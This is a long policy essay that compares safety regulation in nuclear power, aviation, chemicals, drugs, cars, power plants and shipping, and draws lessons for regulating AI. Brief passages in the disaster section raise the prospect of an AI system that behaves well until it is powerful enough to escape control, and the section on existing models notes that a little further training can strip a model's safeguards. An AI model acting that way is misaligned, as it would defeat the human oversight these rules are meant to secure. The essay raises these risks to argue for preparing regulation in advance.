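Nuclear regulators tightened safety rules before any commercial plant had suffered a disaster, although an accident at an experimental army reactor had killed three men in 1961. ALARA, the hearings on emergency cooling and much of the increase in licensing times all came before Three Mile Island. A lawsuit and the regulators' own doubts about safety were enough, even though this was the industry whose costs rose the most. The regulators already had broad powers, so they didn't need Congress to pass a new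 law each time. Disasters seem to matter most when a government has yet to create such powers.

### Disasters that changed little

On 17 April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them volunteers who had come to fight a fire there. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules that August. The main result was the EPA's January 2017 rule, most of which the next administration rescinded before it took effect. Even the original version didn't add ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals it covered. Federal investigators had concluded in 2016 that somebody started the fire deliberately, which gave the rule's opponents another argument.

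A law can also be slow to follow a deadlier accident. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators made 50 recommendations, and the two houses of Congress passed competing bills. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that negotiators had agreed to require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but had not agreed on the rules for military aircraft. They announced a deal on the military rules on 7 December, and Newsday's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) said a vote was expected within days. By then, more than 22 months had passed since the collision, longer than the whole process took in three of the four cases above.

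### Counting disasters instead of laws

Histories of regulation usually start with a law and look back for its cause, so they offer little evidence of how often disasters lead to laws. The FDA's own history, for example, correctly notes that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time a public health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster.

Suppose a country has 100 disasters in fifty years. Ten of them lead to a safety law, and two more safety laws pass without a disaster. Someone who studies only the laws will find that ten of the twelve followed a disaster, and may conclude that a safety law almost always needs a disaster first, but will miss the 90 disasters that led to no law.

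A safety law can also follow a disaster by coincidence. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* counts 80 mid-air collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, so any aviation law passed in those years would have come shortly after a collision, whatever its real cause. In 1949, a collision at Arlington, just outside Washington, killed 55 people but did not lead to a new agency, and accounts of how the FAA began rarely mention it.

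A better test is to start with disasters and see whether policy changes afterward. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used 85 countries' ratings of their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities between 2007 and 2015. About three-quarters reported improvement. But countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe natural disasters reported no more improvement than the others, and if anything slightly less. One possible reason is that governments spend money on recovery instead of prevention.

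This is only indirect evidence about rules for industry, because governments were assessing themselves and there is no company to blame or charge for a flood. Results also varied a lot around the average. Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) describes a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States, in which the amount of policy change depended on a combination of factors, notably deaths and media coverage. In a working paper on climate policy, Galanis (2026) argues that disasters can increase public concern about a problem and still reduce the amount of policy that governments produce.

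DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, and that experience has to accumulate first. The 1958 collisions fit this well, and so do the sulfanilamide deaths if one counts the earlier drugs that had harmed people.

### What if the first disaster is too large?

Learning from disasters works only if enough people survive to apply the lesson. Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, and the law that followed protected people who took new drugs afterwards. Some AI researchers fear an accident that would kill most of humanity or leave people permanently unable to control AI systems. If that were the first serious accident, a government that had waited for one before writing a safety rule would be too late.

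People usually reply that smaller accidents will come first and serve as warnings. There is some historical support for this. Most of thalidomide's victims lived outside the United States, so a country can learn from harm elsewhere, and the Nader affair suggests that a scandal may be enough to prompt a costly safety rule.

How far one should rely on small failures to prompt a rule before a catastrophe depends on how common they are and how many legislators need to see before acting. Suppose small failures happen 20 times as often as catastrophic ones and have the same causes. If both kinds occur at random and at steady rates, the chance that at least one small failure comes before the first catastrophe is 20 in 21, or about 95%. If legislators act only after five small failures, the chance that all five come before the catastrophe falls to about 78%. Either way, legislators still need time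 to pass a law and put it into effect.

The assumption about causes is the weakest part of this, as it is with chemical spills and explosions. An AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control might not fail on a small scale first. People also ignore warnings. After the Colgan crash, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board complained that her agency had made the same recommendations "time after time after time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadly plane crash near Buffalo underscores safety gap, official says*.

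Anyone who wants AI developers to bear a larger safety cost therefore has good reason to draft the rules before an accident. Congress has tended to pass whatever was ready, even when it didn't match what had gone wrong, so a poor proposal may pass because a better one isn't ready. There is also a case for giving a regulator general powers early, because an agency that already has the authority might tighten its rules after a near miss that would never prompt Congress to act.

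## Are newcomers made to pay more than incumbents?

Newcomers usually are made to pay more. After a disaster, legislators may have enough votes to pass a costly safety rule, but they still have to decide who will pay, and they tend to choose plants and products that don't exist yet. Exempting existing plants and products from a new rule, or holding them to an older, weaker one, is called grandfathering. It makes rules easier to pass but also makes them weaker precedents, because the cost a rule adds to a new plant is poor evidence of what the owners of existing plants would have accepted.

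### Why legislators spare what already exists

The economist Robert Stavins gives some respectable reasons for holding new plants to stricter pollution standards than old ones in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005). Building pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than adding them to an old one, and many people think it unfair to change the rules after someone has invested.

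Political pressure also favours incumbents. The owners and workers of an existing plant know what they stand to lose, and they have a representative in Congress. An unbuilt plant has no workers, and its future owner may not yet know there will be a reason to lobby. In the 1960s, Californians successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already owned, but future buyers of new cars never organised in the same way.

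Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that Congress had gone further and created two separate systems. In his account, agencies set standards for old risks, such as cars and coal, and a firm carries on until the agency proves there is a problem and orders a change. Agencies screen new risks, such as reactors and food additives, and a firm may not begin until it has shown that its product is acceptable.

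The choice between standards and screening determines who pays when safety is uncertain. An agency that sets standards has to gather the evidence itself, and every year of delay saves the firm money. Under screening, the firm pays for the tests and loses money while it waits. Huber imagines a perfectly safe pesticide that needs $20 million of tests and would earn its maker $19 million. The maker would never submit it, and farmers would not know they had missed a useful product.

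Huber thought Congress preferred this arrangement because it believed keeping out a new risk was cheaper than cleaning up an old one. But new products often replace more dangerous ones. The FDA could not approve the sweetener aspartame merely because it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. Huber wanted agencies to make that comparison. His case depends heavily on his claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. He supports it with examples rather than data, and some new products, such as thalidomide, have caused severe harm.

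### What a 20% surcharge does to an old plant

Suppose a power plant costs $800 million to build. Its upkeep costs nothing at first and rises by $1 million a year, so a 30-year-old plant costs $30 million a year to maintain. Ignoring interest, an owner who replaces the plant every T years pays this much a year on average, in millions of dollars:

800 ÷ T + T ÷ 2

The total is lowest when T is 40, at $40 million a year. An old plant is worth keeping until its upkeep exceeds the average yearly cost of a new one, which also happens at 40.

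Now a safety rule adds 20% to the cost of a new plant and nothing to the cost of an old one. A new plant costs $960 million, its best lifetime rises to 43.8 years, and its average cost rises to $43.8 million a year. Nothing about the old plant has changed, but replacing it has become more expensive, so the owner runs it for almost four more years. (At 5% interest, an owner who would otherwise have replaced the plant at 40 waits about five.)

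Whether this makes people less safe depends on how much safer new plants would have been than old ones without the rule. Suppose the old plant does 10 units of harm a year, and a new one would do 4 without the rule and 3 with it. Running the old plant for 3.8 extra years adds about 23 units of harm. The rule then prevents one unit a year, so it takes about another 23 years to make up for the delay. Cumulative harm therefore stays higher than it would have been without the rule for nearly 27 years after the old plant would have closed.

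If an unregulated new plant would have done 10 units of harm, the same as the old one, the delay adds no harm and the rule prevents 7 units a year once the new plant opens. The perverse result occurs only when the technology is getting much safer on its own. Stavins adds that the effect will be worst for long-lasting equipment.

### Old boilers and new scrubbers

American air pollution law is the best-studied case. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal limits for new power plants but left most existing ones to the states, and in 1977 Congress added a stricter permit process called New Source Review. Large new coal boilers had to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by up to 90%, which in practice meant buying a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites a government estimate that installing a scrubber on a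 fairly small boiler costs $25 million to $150 million.

Lawmakers expected the exempt boilers to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of those running in 1977 were still running in 2018. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), the exemption has done serious and lasting damage to public health.

Old boilers might have survived for other reasons, such as cheap coal. To isolate the exemption's effect, the published version of the boiler study, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), compares exempt boilers with regulated ones while allowing for state rules. It finds that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, roughly 15% of exempt boilers would close over ten years, instead of a third.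 Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

The researchers estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. Their 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, so the effect on retirement is much better established than the cost to society.

Earlier studies cited by Stavins disagree about whether total pollution rose. Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady (1988) concluded that delayed retirement had harmed the environment. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) found that regulation had raised the average age of plants by more than 22%, but mostly found no effect of age on emissions. Age may not have mattered much because new plants had stopped becoming more efficient in the 1970s.

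The 1981 emission standards for new cars raised carbon monoxide emissions at first, because people kept their old cars longer. Howard Gruenspecht (1982) estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5%. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990.

The exemption for old power plants also gave their owners a reason to avoid improvements, because a plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification". In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that tougher enforcement reduced investment in exempt plants but had no discernible effect on emissions.

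In 1990 Congress adopted a better method for sulphur dioxide. It capped total emissions and let plants trade allowances, so emissions from old boilers had a price too. But Congress might never have passed the original Act if it had required every coal plant in the country to install a scrubber at once.

### 62,000 chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over most industrial chemicals. About 62,000 were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and their makers could keep selling them without supplying any safety data. To require tests, the EPA first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it, often without the data that tests would have provided. Writing a rule to require tests took two to ten years.

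*Actions Are Needed to Improve the Effectiveness of EPA's Chemical Review Program* (Stephenson, 2006) reports that by 2006 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. It had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Its 1989 rule phasing out most uses of asbestos failed in court in 1991 because, as GAO explains, the judges did not find "substantial evidence" for it.

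A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started producing a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical. The agency mostly predicted a chemical's dangers by comparing it with similar molecules. Even so, it acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals.

In 2016 Congress tried to correct this with a law that required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, but the law also required a formal decision on each new chemical before anyone could make it. GAO found that the EPA missed all but one of the later deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals, and that it decided on new chemicals within the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. Existing chemicals stay on sale during these delays, while new ones have to wait. Mondaq's *GAO WatchBlog Item Looks at Earlier Report on EPA's New Chemicals Program* reports GAO's warning that such delays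 could favour existing chemicals over "potentially safer new chemicals".

Restricting an old chemical is still hard. On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the court again found the agency's evidence insufficient. Congress may change the law again, and critics of a Senate bill say it would weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

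### Old drugs and licensed reactors

Congress was stricter with old drugs. The 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness also applied, after a two-year grace period, to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge them, and from 1966 expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 products. The panels relied mainly on existing studies and material the makers submitted, so companies didn't have to repeat decades of trials.

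By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided. This is a rare case of a regulator removing a large share of an industry's existing products. But it took more than twenty years, and the FDA moved faster only after public health groups sued. Makers could often keep selling a drug while they contested the finding against it.

Some drugs from before 1938 stayed on the market without approval. Doctors had used colchicine for gout for centuries before a company ran trials and won approval in 2009, along with a period of exclusive sales. Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon (2010) report that the price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85. Ending an exemption can raise prices for customers if one firm does the testing and is rewarded with a monopoly.

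Nuclear regulators, by contrast, made it harder for themselves to order changes to existing plants. After the costly redesigns of the 1970s, the NRC adopted a stronger backfit rule in 1985. A court struck it down because it seemed to let the agency consider cost even when setting the minimum level of safety, and the NRC reissued it in 1988. Before ordering a change to a licensed reactor, the agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the reactor breaks an existing rule or falls below "adequate protection".

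After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC used that exception to order backup equipment at every American reactor. Its staff also recommended filtered vents for about 30 reactors similar to those at Fukushima, at roughly $15 million each, but their own calculation justified the expense only if it included benefits that couldn't be given a dollar value. The commissioners chose cheaper measures. By contrast, since 2009 the designers of new reactors have had to plan for the impact of a large airliner, a requirement that doesn't apply to existing reactors.

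The backfit rule is easy to defend because an old reactor has fewer years left to benefit from a costly improvement, and its owner needs some assurance that the rules won't change every year. But the rule can leave the country's oldest reactors the least protected.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 received its type certificate in 1967. Fifty years later the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to that design. A changed aircraft has to meet current standards in the areas the change affects, unless that would be impractical, but it can meet older standards elsewhere.

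The Boeing 737 MAX lacked the modern system for alerting pilots to faults that regulators would have required in a new design. According to the Seattle Times, Boeing had told the FAA that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if they needed that training.

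The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States, and the direct cost to Boeing exceeded $20 billion.

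Grandfathering was not the only cause. The software was new, so current safety rules applied to it, and Boeing's engineers misjudged how dangerous its failure would be. They could have made the same mistake on an entirely new aircraft. But Boeing wanted to keep the old approval and the cheap pilot training that came with it, which gave it a strong reason to use software to hide the plane's differences. An international panel also criticised the FAA for examining the changes piece by piece instead of considering the whole aircraft.

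Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that tightened oversight of Boeing's in-house inspectors and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and the FAA to reconsider its rules for changed designs. The law also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving airliners that lacked modern alerting systems. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval at that deadline, and Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

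### How incumbents gain from costly entry

A rule that burdens newcomers can raise an exempt firm's profits. In the power plant example, nobody builds a new plant until it can earn an average of $43.8 million a year instead of $40 million. If demand is strong enough for someone to build, every old plant also earns the extra $3.8 million, although its own costs haven't changed.

Stavins points out that firms can profit from a rule that applies to them. If the rule limits what each firm produces, prices rise, and profits stay high as long as something keeps new competitors out. A firm may also support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. This explains why an established company might ask for regulation, but it doesn't show that the regulation is bad, because a rule that benefits a firm can also save lives.

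How much did each industry's apparent success in bearing safety costs depend on sparing what already existed?

| Rule | Did existing products or plants have to comply? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal car standards | No | 6.1% of a new car's price |
| Proof that a drug works | Yes, but mostly on existing evidence | 60% to 100% on top of a new drug's development cost |
| Less flammable fuel tanks | Yes | Under 1% of a typical new airliner's price |
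| OSHA process safety | Yes | 0.07% of revenue or less, on average, at larger plants |
| REACH registration | Yes, by 2018 | 0.048% of sales |

The rules that applied in full to existing products were cheap, while the expensive rules applied mainly to new products. There are only five cases and the measures differ, so this pattern may not hold generally. Reactors are a partial exception because the owners of finished plants paid for substantial changes after Three Mile Island, though most of those owners were monopolies.

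The exemption for existing cars mainly spared drivers. Ford and General Motors had to meet the standards on every new car they built, so established companies did bear the 6%. By contrast, an exempt power company could keep earning money from the same boiler for forty years.

### What is an existing AI model?

AI developers look more like carmakers in this respect. They replace their main models within months, so an exemption for models already on sale would be worth little a year later. The surcharge in the power plant example lengthened the old plant's life by almost 10%. The same proportional increase would add 17 days to a model's six-month life. Grandfathering would therefore do less damage in AI than in electricity, but it would also win less support, because developers would soon have to pay anyway.

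That assumes regulators can tell a new model from an old one, but developers often make a "new" model by training an existing one further. If modifications escaped review, developers would have the same reason as Boeing to keep modifying. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines say that a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Computing is fairly easy to measure, but a much smaller amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. Models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are even harder to regulate, because anyone with a copy can keep running it whatever the law requires.

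Huber's main objection to screening may not apply to AI either. He assumed that a new product is usually safer than the one it replaces. A new AI model may have better safeguards than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do more. In that case, a rule that kept the older model in use longer could reduce total risk.

An entry barrier could still protect established AI companies, even if it didn't protect their old models. A safety test that costs $15 million adds 15% to a $100 million project but only 1.5% to a $1 billion one. To avoid this, California reserved the heaviest duties in its 2025 law on frontier AI for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is close to the reverse of grandfathering, since the largest firms pay most and a newcomer pays less until it grows. However, a small company could still build something dangerous under the lighter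 duties.

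## What happens when safety rules stop at a border?

Some companies avoid a safety rule by moving the activity to a country with weaker rules, a practice economists call regulatory arbitrage. This moves the danger abroad instead of removing it. A national rule can also fail when no company moves, because foreign firms that never paid for the safety measure can charge less in the regulated country and take customers from the firms that did.

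Governments can prevent this undercutting fairly easily when the rule concerns the product. The United States requires airbags in every new car sold there, and inspectors can check an imported car as easily as a domestic one. Rules about how a factory operates are much harder to apply to imports. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a drum of solvent whether it came from a plant that spent heavily on preventing explosions or one that spent nothing.

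### How far does industry move?

Some car battery recycling shifted from the United States to Mexico after the United States made its limit on lead in the air ten times stricter in 2009 and Mexico left its own unchanged. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021), a summary of research by Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, reports that American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose fourfold between January 2009 and the end of 2014, after several flat years. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% over the previous five years. The air around American plants became much cleaner, but low birthweight became more common within two miles of the Mexican plants, compared with areas slightly further away.

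The move of battery recycling to Mexico is close to a worst case. The industry emits a lot of lead, used batteries are easy to truck across a border, and Mexico already had plants that could take them. Other industries have mostly moved much less. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, as the Clean Air Act became stricter, and found that regulated firms increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. An earlier version of the study puts the total increase at only about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. The most heavily regulated firms did not particularly favour developing countries.

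Studies of trade find similar effects, some of them larger. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) attributed about 10% of the change in American trade with Canada and Mexico to the cost of pollution rules. Jevan Cherniwchan and Nouri Najjar (2020) found that stricter Canadian air standards cut the export revenue of the average continuing exporter by about 20%. Europe's carbon market has had little or no measurable effect on trade, but most of the data come from years when permits were cheap.

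Even where rules affect trade, relocation explains little of the fall in pollution. Between 1987 and 2001, American factories increased their output by 24% and cut their air pollution by about 25%, so pollution ended up 49 percentage points lower than if it had grown as fast as output. Levinson (2009) estimated that imports accounted for only about 4 of those points. Most of the rest came from cleaner production.

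These results are limited as precedents because governments may set weaker rules for industries that would otherwise leave, which is one reason early studies often found no effect on trade. The modest movement in the data is therefore a response to rules that governments were willing to impose, and a much more expensive rule might drive out far more of an industry.

Drug companies run many of their trials abroad, largely because they can recruit patients there faster and more cheaply, but they still have to satisfy the FDA if they want to sell the drug in America. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2010 that 80% of the applications for new medicines approved in fiscal year 2008 included data from foreign trials, and that more than half of the trial participants were outside the United States. Enforcement is weak, especially abroad. The FDA inspected 1.9% of the American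 trial sites and only 0.7% of the foreign ones.

Shipping looks like the most mobile industry. A ship comes under the safety laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose from many countries with "open" registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register about 45% of the world fleet by carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Greeks own more shipping capacity than anyone else, but To Vima reports that only 562 of their 5,124 ships fly the Greek flag.

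Owners also choose a flag for its taxes and for the freedom to hire cheaper crews, so that 45% doesn't measure how many are avoiding safety rules. The big open registries also aren't especially lax. In MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest have at most one poor mark on 19 criteria. The table comes from the shipowners' association, but Lloyd's List reports that Liberia is also on European and Asian port inspectors' "white lists" of flags with good safety records.

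Port inspections probably explain much of this. A port can inspect any ship that calls there, whatever its flag, and detain it if it is unsafe. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid flags that get their ships delayed.

Inspections matter less to ships that don't need those ports. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers used to evade sanctions, often poorly maintained, uninsured and with unclear ownership. In 2025, the time ships took on average to change flags after being sanctioned fell by half.

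### Making market access depend on compliance

The main remedy for both problems, as with port inspections, is for a country with a large market to let foreign firms in only if they meet its standards, wherever they build their products. Firms then can't avoid the safety costs on sales to that country by moving their factories, and foreign rivals can't undercut local firms there by leaving out the safety measure.

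How much a firm will spend on safety to keep selling in a country depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a firm makes 30% of its sales in a strict country and earns a profit of 20% on all its sales before any spending on safety. Leaving that country would cost it 6% of its worldwide sales (30% × 20%). If it has to build everything to one standard, it will comply as long as the rule costs less than 6% of its worldwide sales. If several countries that together buy 90% of its output adopt the same rule, the limit rises to 18%.

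If the firm can make a separate version for the strict country, it will spend up to 20% of its sales there on safety, but customers elsewhere will get the less safe version. (All these limits are higher if the firm can raise its prices.)

The international regimes for the industries in earlier sections differ mainly in how far they use this threat.

| Regime | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
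|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A UN agency audits governments, and the United States rates them | Its country's airlines can't add American routes |
| Medicines | Each country's own regulator, sometimes through inspections abroad | It can't sell the drug in that country |
| Cars under UN regulations | An approval authority in any participating country | It can lose its approval |
| Cars in the United States | The carmaker, then NHTSA | It faces a recall, or customs turns the car away |
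| Chemicals under REACH | An EU agency and national inspectors | It can't sell in the EU, and may be fined |
| Nuclear power | Other governments, from written reports | It faces questions and criticism |

#### Aviation

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own airlines, aircraft and crews. Other countries accept the certificates if they meet minimum standards written by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. This spares countries from certifying every foreign plane, but it depends on each government doing its own checks properly.

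ICAO has audited countries' aviation safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors use a list of several hundred questions, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions they mark satisfactory. The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Scores for laws, agencies, staff and technical guidance rose by almost 10 points on average, but the score for surveillance rose by only 4.5 points and the score for resolving safety problems by only 2. Countries evidently find it easier to write rules than to enforce them. Progress was also uneven, as scores rose in 50 repeat audits and fell in 39.

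The United States can keep a country's airlines out of its airports, a power ICAO lacks. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, FAA officials began to develop a programme for rating foreign regulators. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) describes two ratings: Category 1 for countries that meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 for those that don't. When Malaysia fell to Category 2 after a 2019 review, its airlines could continue their existing services to the United States but could not start new ones, according to the FAA. Malaysia was back in Category 1 by April 2025. Because the rating applies to the government's oversight, even a careful airline suffers if its regulator is weak, which gives the airline a reason to press for a better one.

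The first assessments found two-thirds of foreign regulators deficient. By 2022, 90% of rated countries met the standards, according to an FAA statement in the Federal Register (2022). Some of this improvement may not be real, because the FAA drops countries from the list after four years without relevant air services or much contact with the agency. But a rise from a third to 90% is large, and the threat of losing access to American passengers very likely contributed to it.

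The FAA has found it harder to penalise a country before completing its assessment. In 2022 it announced that it would freeze a country's airline services to the United States at their current level as soon as it notified the country of a serious concern. It suspended the policy two years later, after receiving questions about it, and proposed putting an asterisk beside the country's rating instead.

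#### Medicines, cars and chemicals

In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes shared technical standards for testing medicines. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence in several countries, which makes compliance cheaper. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, and it may reject a company's data if the company breaks the standards.

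Two competing systems regulate car safety. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a member country tests a design against a UN regulation and approves it, and the other countries that apply that regulation accept the approval. The United States stayed out of this agreement and relies on carmakers to certify their own cars. A car built only to UN regulations generally can't enter the United States for ordinary use until it is 25 years old. Both systems apply to foreign carmakers, but a company that sells in both markets has to meet two sets of rules, and some of the added cost doesn't make its cars safer.

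Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, the importer of a chemical made abroad, or a representative the foreign maker appoints in the EU, must supply its safety data. The European Chemicals Agency checks a sample of the data, and national authorities inspect firms and set the fines. REACH shows that a market as large as the EU can make foreign firms produce safety data, but registration cost only about 0.05% of the industry's sales, so we can't conclude that such a market could make them bear a heavy cost.

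#### Nuclear power

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, has no comparable penalty. A power plant doesn't cross borders, so there is usually no product to turn away, even though fallout from an accident can spread across a continent. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls it an "incentive" convention with "non-coercive" peer review in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Governments report on their own safety, answer other governments' written questions, and discuss the reports at a meeting, normally every three years. NTI notes that the convention has no verification provisions.

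For the latest meeting, in April 2026, 13 of the 98 members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety filed no report, 11 filed late and 11 did not attend, according to the contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026). The parties responded by "highly" encouraging every member to take part. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, which makes their failure to report less serious. But China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, filed late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received.

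Peer review has some value. Governments asked 5,481 questions before the meeting and received answers to all but 79, and a regulator may well fix a problem to avoid having to explain it to foreign experts. But a government willing to accept the embarrassment can ignore the advice.

### Do strict rules spread by themselves?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide, even where no law requires it. Bradford argues this happens when the market is too big to abandon, its regulator is capable and strict, its customers can't easily move elsewhere, and making separate versions of the product would be difficult or expensive.

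Since July 2006 the EU has banned lead, mercury and several other substances from most new electrical equipment, with some exemptions. Manufacturers largely switched to lead-free solder in consumer electronics for every market, because running two production lines and stocking two sets of parts would have cost more. Congress never passed an equivalent law, but most Americans ended up with lead-free phones and computers.

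Pedestrian protection in cars did not spread in this way. In 2005 the EU began to phase in tests of how badly the front of a car would injure the head and legs of someone it hit. American standards had no such tests, and carmakers continued to sell pickups and SUVs in the United States that they had not designed to pass the European ones. They already built different models and versions for the two markets, so they could comply in Europe without paying to change their American vehicles. NHTSA did not propose a head-protection test until 2024.

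Sometimes governments copy a rule even when companies don't apply it voluntarily. South Korea passed a chemicals law similar to REACH in 2013. This is slower and less certain than voluntary adoption, since each government has to overcome objections from industry. Rules about production methods are the least likely to spread without government action. The stricter American limit on lead did not make Mexican recycling plants cleaner, and it increased the number of batteries they received.

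### Which of these does AI resemble?

Governments can regulate an AI model sold as an online service much as they regulate a foreign airline or medicine. The developer can run the model from anywhere, but it wants paying customers in large markets, and a government can forbid it to serve them. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers can respond by withholding models. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU because it considered regulation there too unpredictable.

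Whether such rules would spread depends on how the safety measure works. A developer can easily apply a content filter only to European users, much as a carmaker can sell a different bonnet in Europe. Training a separate, safer model for Europe would cost far more, so a rule about training is more likely to affect the model everyone uses.

Threatening to cut off market access works much less well against a developer that publishes its model's weights, because users can copy the files without going through customs. The threat may also fail if the danger comes from a model that the developer uses only internally. As with nuclear power, an accident could harm people in countries where the developer sells nothing. If governments had no other means of enforcement, they might be left with something like the nuclear convention, in which they question one another's reports but cannot force one another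 to act.

AI depends on equipment that few companies can supply, which gives some governments another way to apply safety rules abroad. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. The governments that control these supplies could block sales to anyone who rejects a safety rule. The main nuclear exporters already set a similar condition to prevent the spread of weapons. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of all their nuclear material, but they have not set comparable conditions for reactor safety.

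This would work best for new chips, because a buyer can keep using the ones it already has. It would do little about models small enough to run on ordinary computers. Rivalry between states could also keep the suppliers from agreeing on the conditions.

Large data centres take years to build and need a great deal of electricity, so they are much harder to move than a ship's registration. But a developer can keep its staff in one country and rent computers in another, much as a Greek shipowner can register a tanker in Liberia. A government that regulates only the developers based in its own country would miss foreign companies that rent computers there. It could cover them by requiring data centre owners to find out who is training large models on their machines and refuse those who don't comply.

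## What let firms carry these costs, and what made the rules hold?

When a safety rule covers every firm in a market, they can all raise prices at about the same time, so customers pay much of the cost. That helps explain how firms could afford the rules, but not why they obeyed them, since a firm that cheats can charge the higher price and keep the money it should have spent on safety.

### Who pays when every firm's costs rise?

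Suppose a product sells for $100 in a competitive market, and a new rule adds $10 to the cost of making each one, whoever makes it. If firms add the full $10 to the price, some customers stop buying, and firms cut their prices a little to keep their factories busy. As RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014) explains, the side of the market that is less sensitive to price ends up paying more. The share that customers pay is roughly:

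supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

Each response is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The table assumes a supply response of 2.

| Fall in purchases when the price rises 1% | Customers pay | Firms absorb | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $8.00 | $2.00 | 4% |
| 2% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 10% |
| 6% | $2.50 | $7.50 | 15% |

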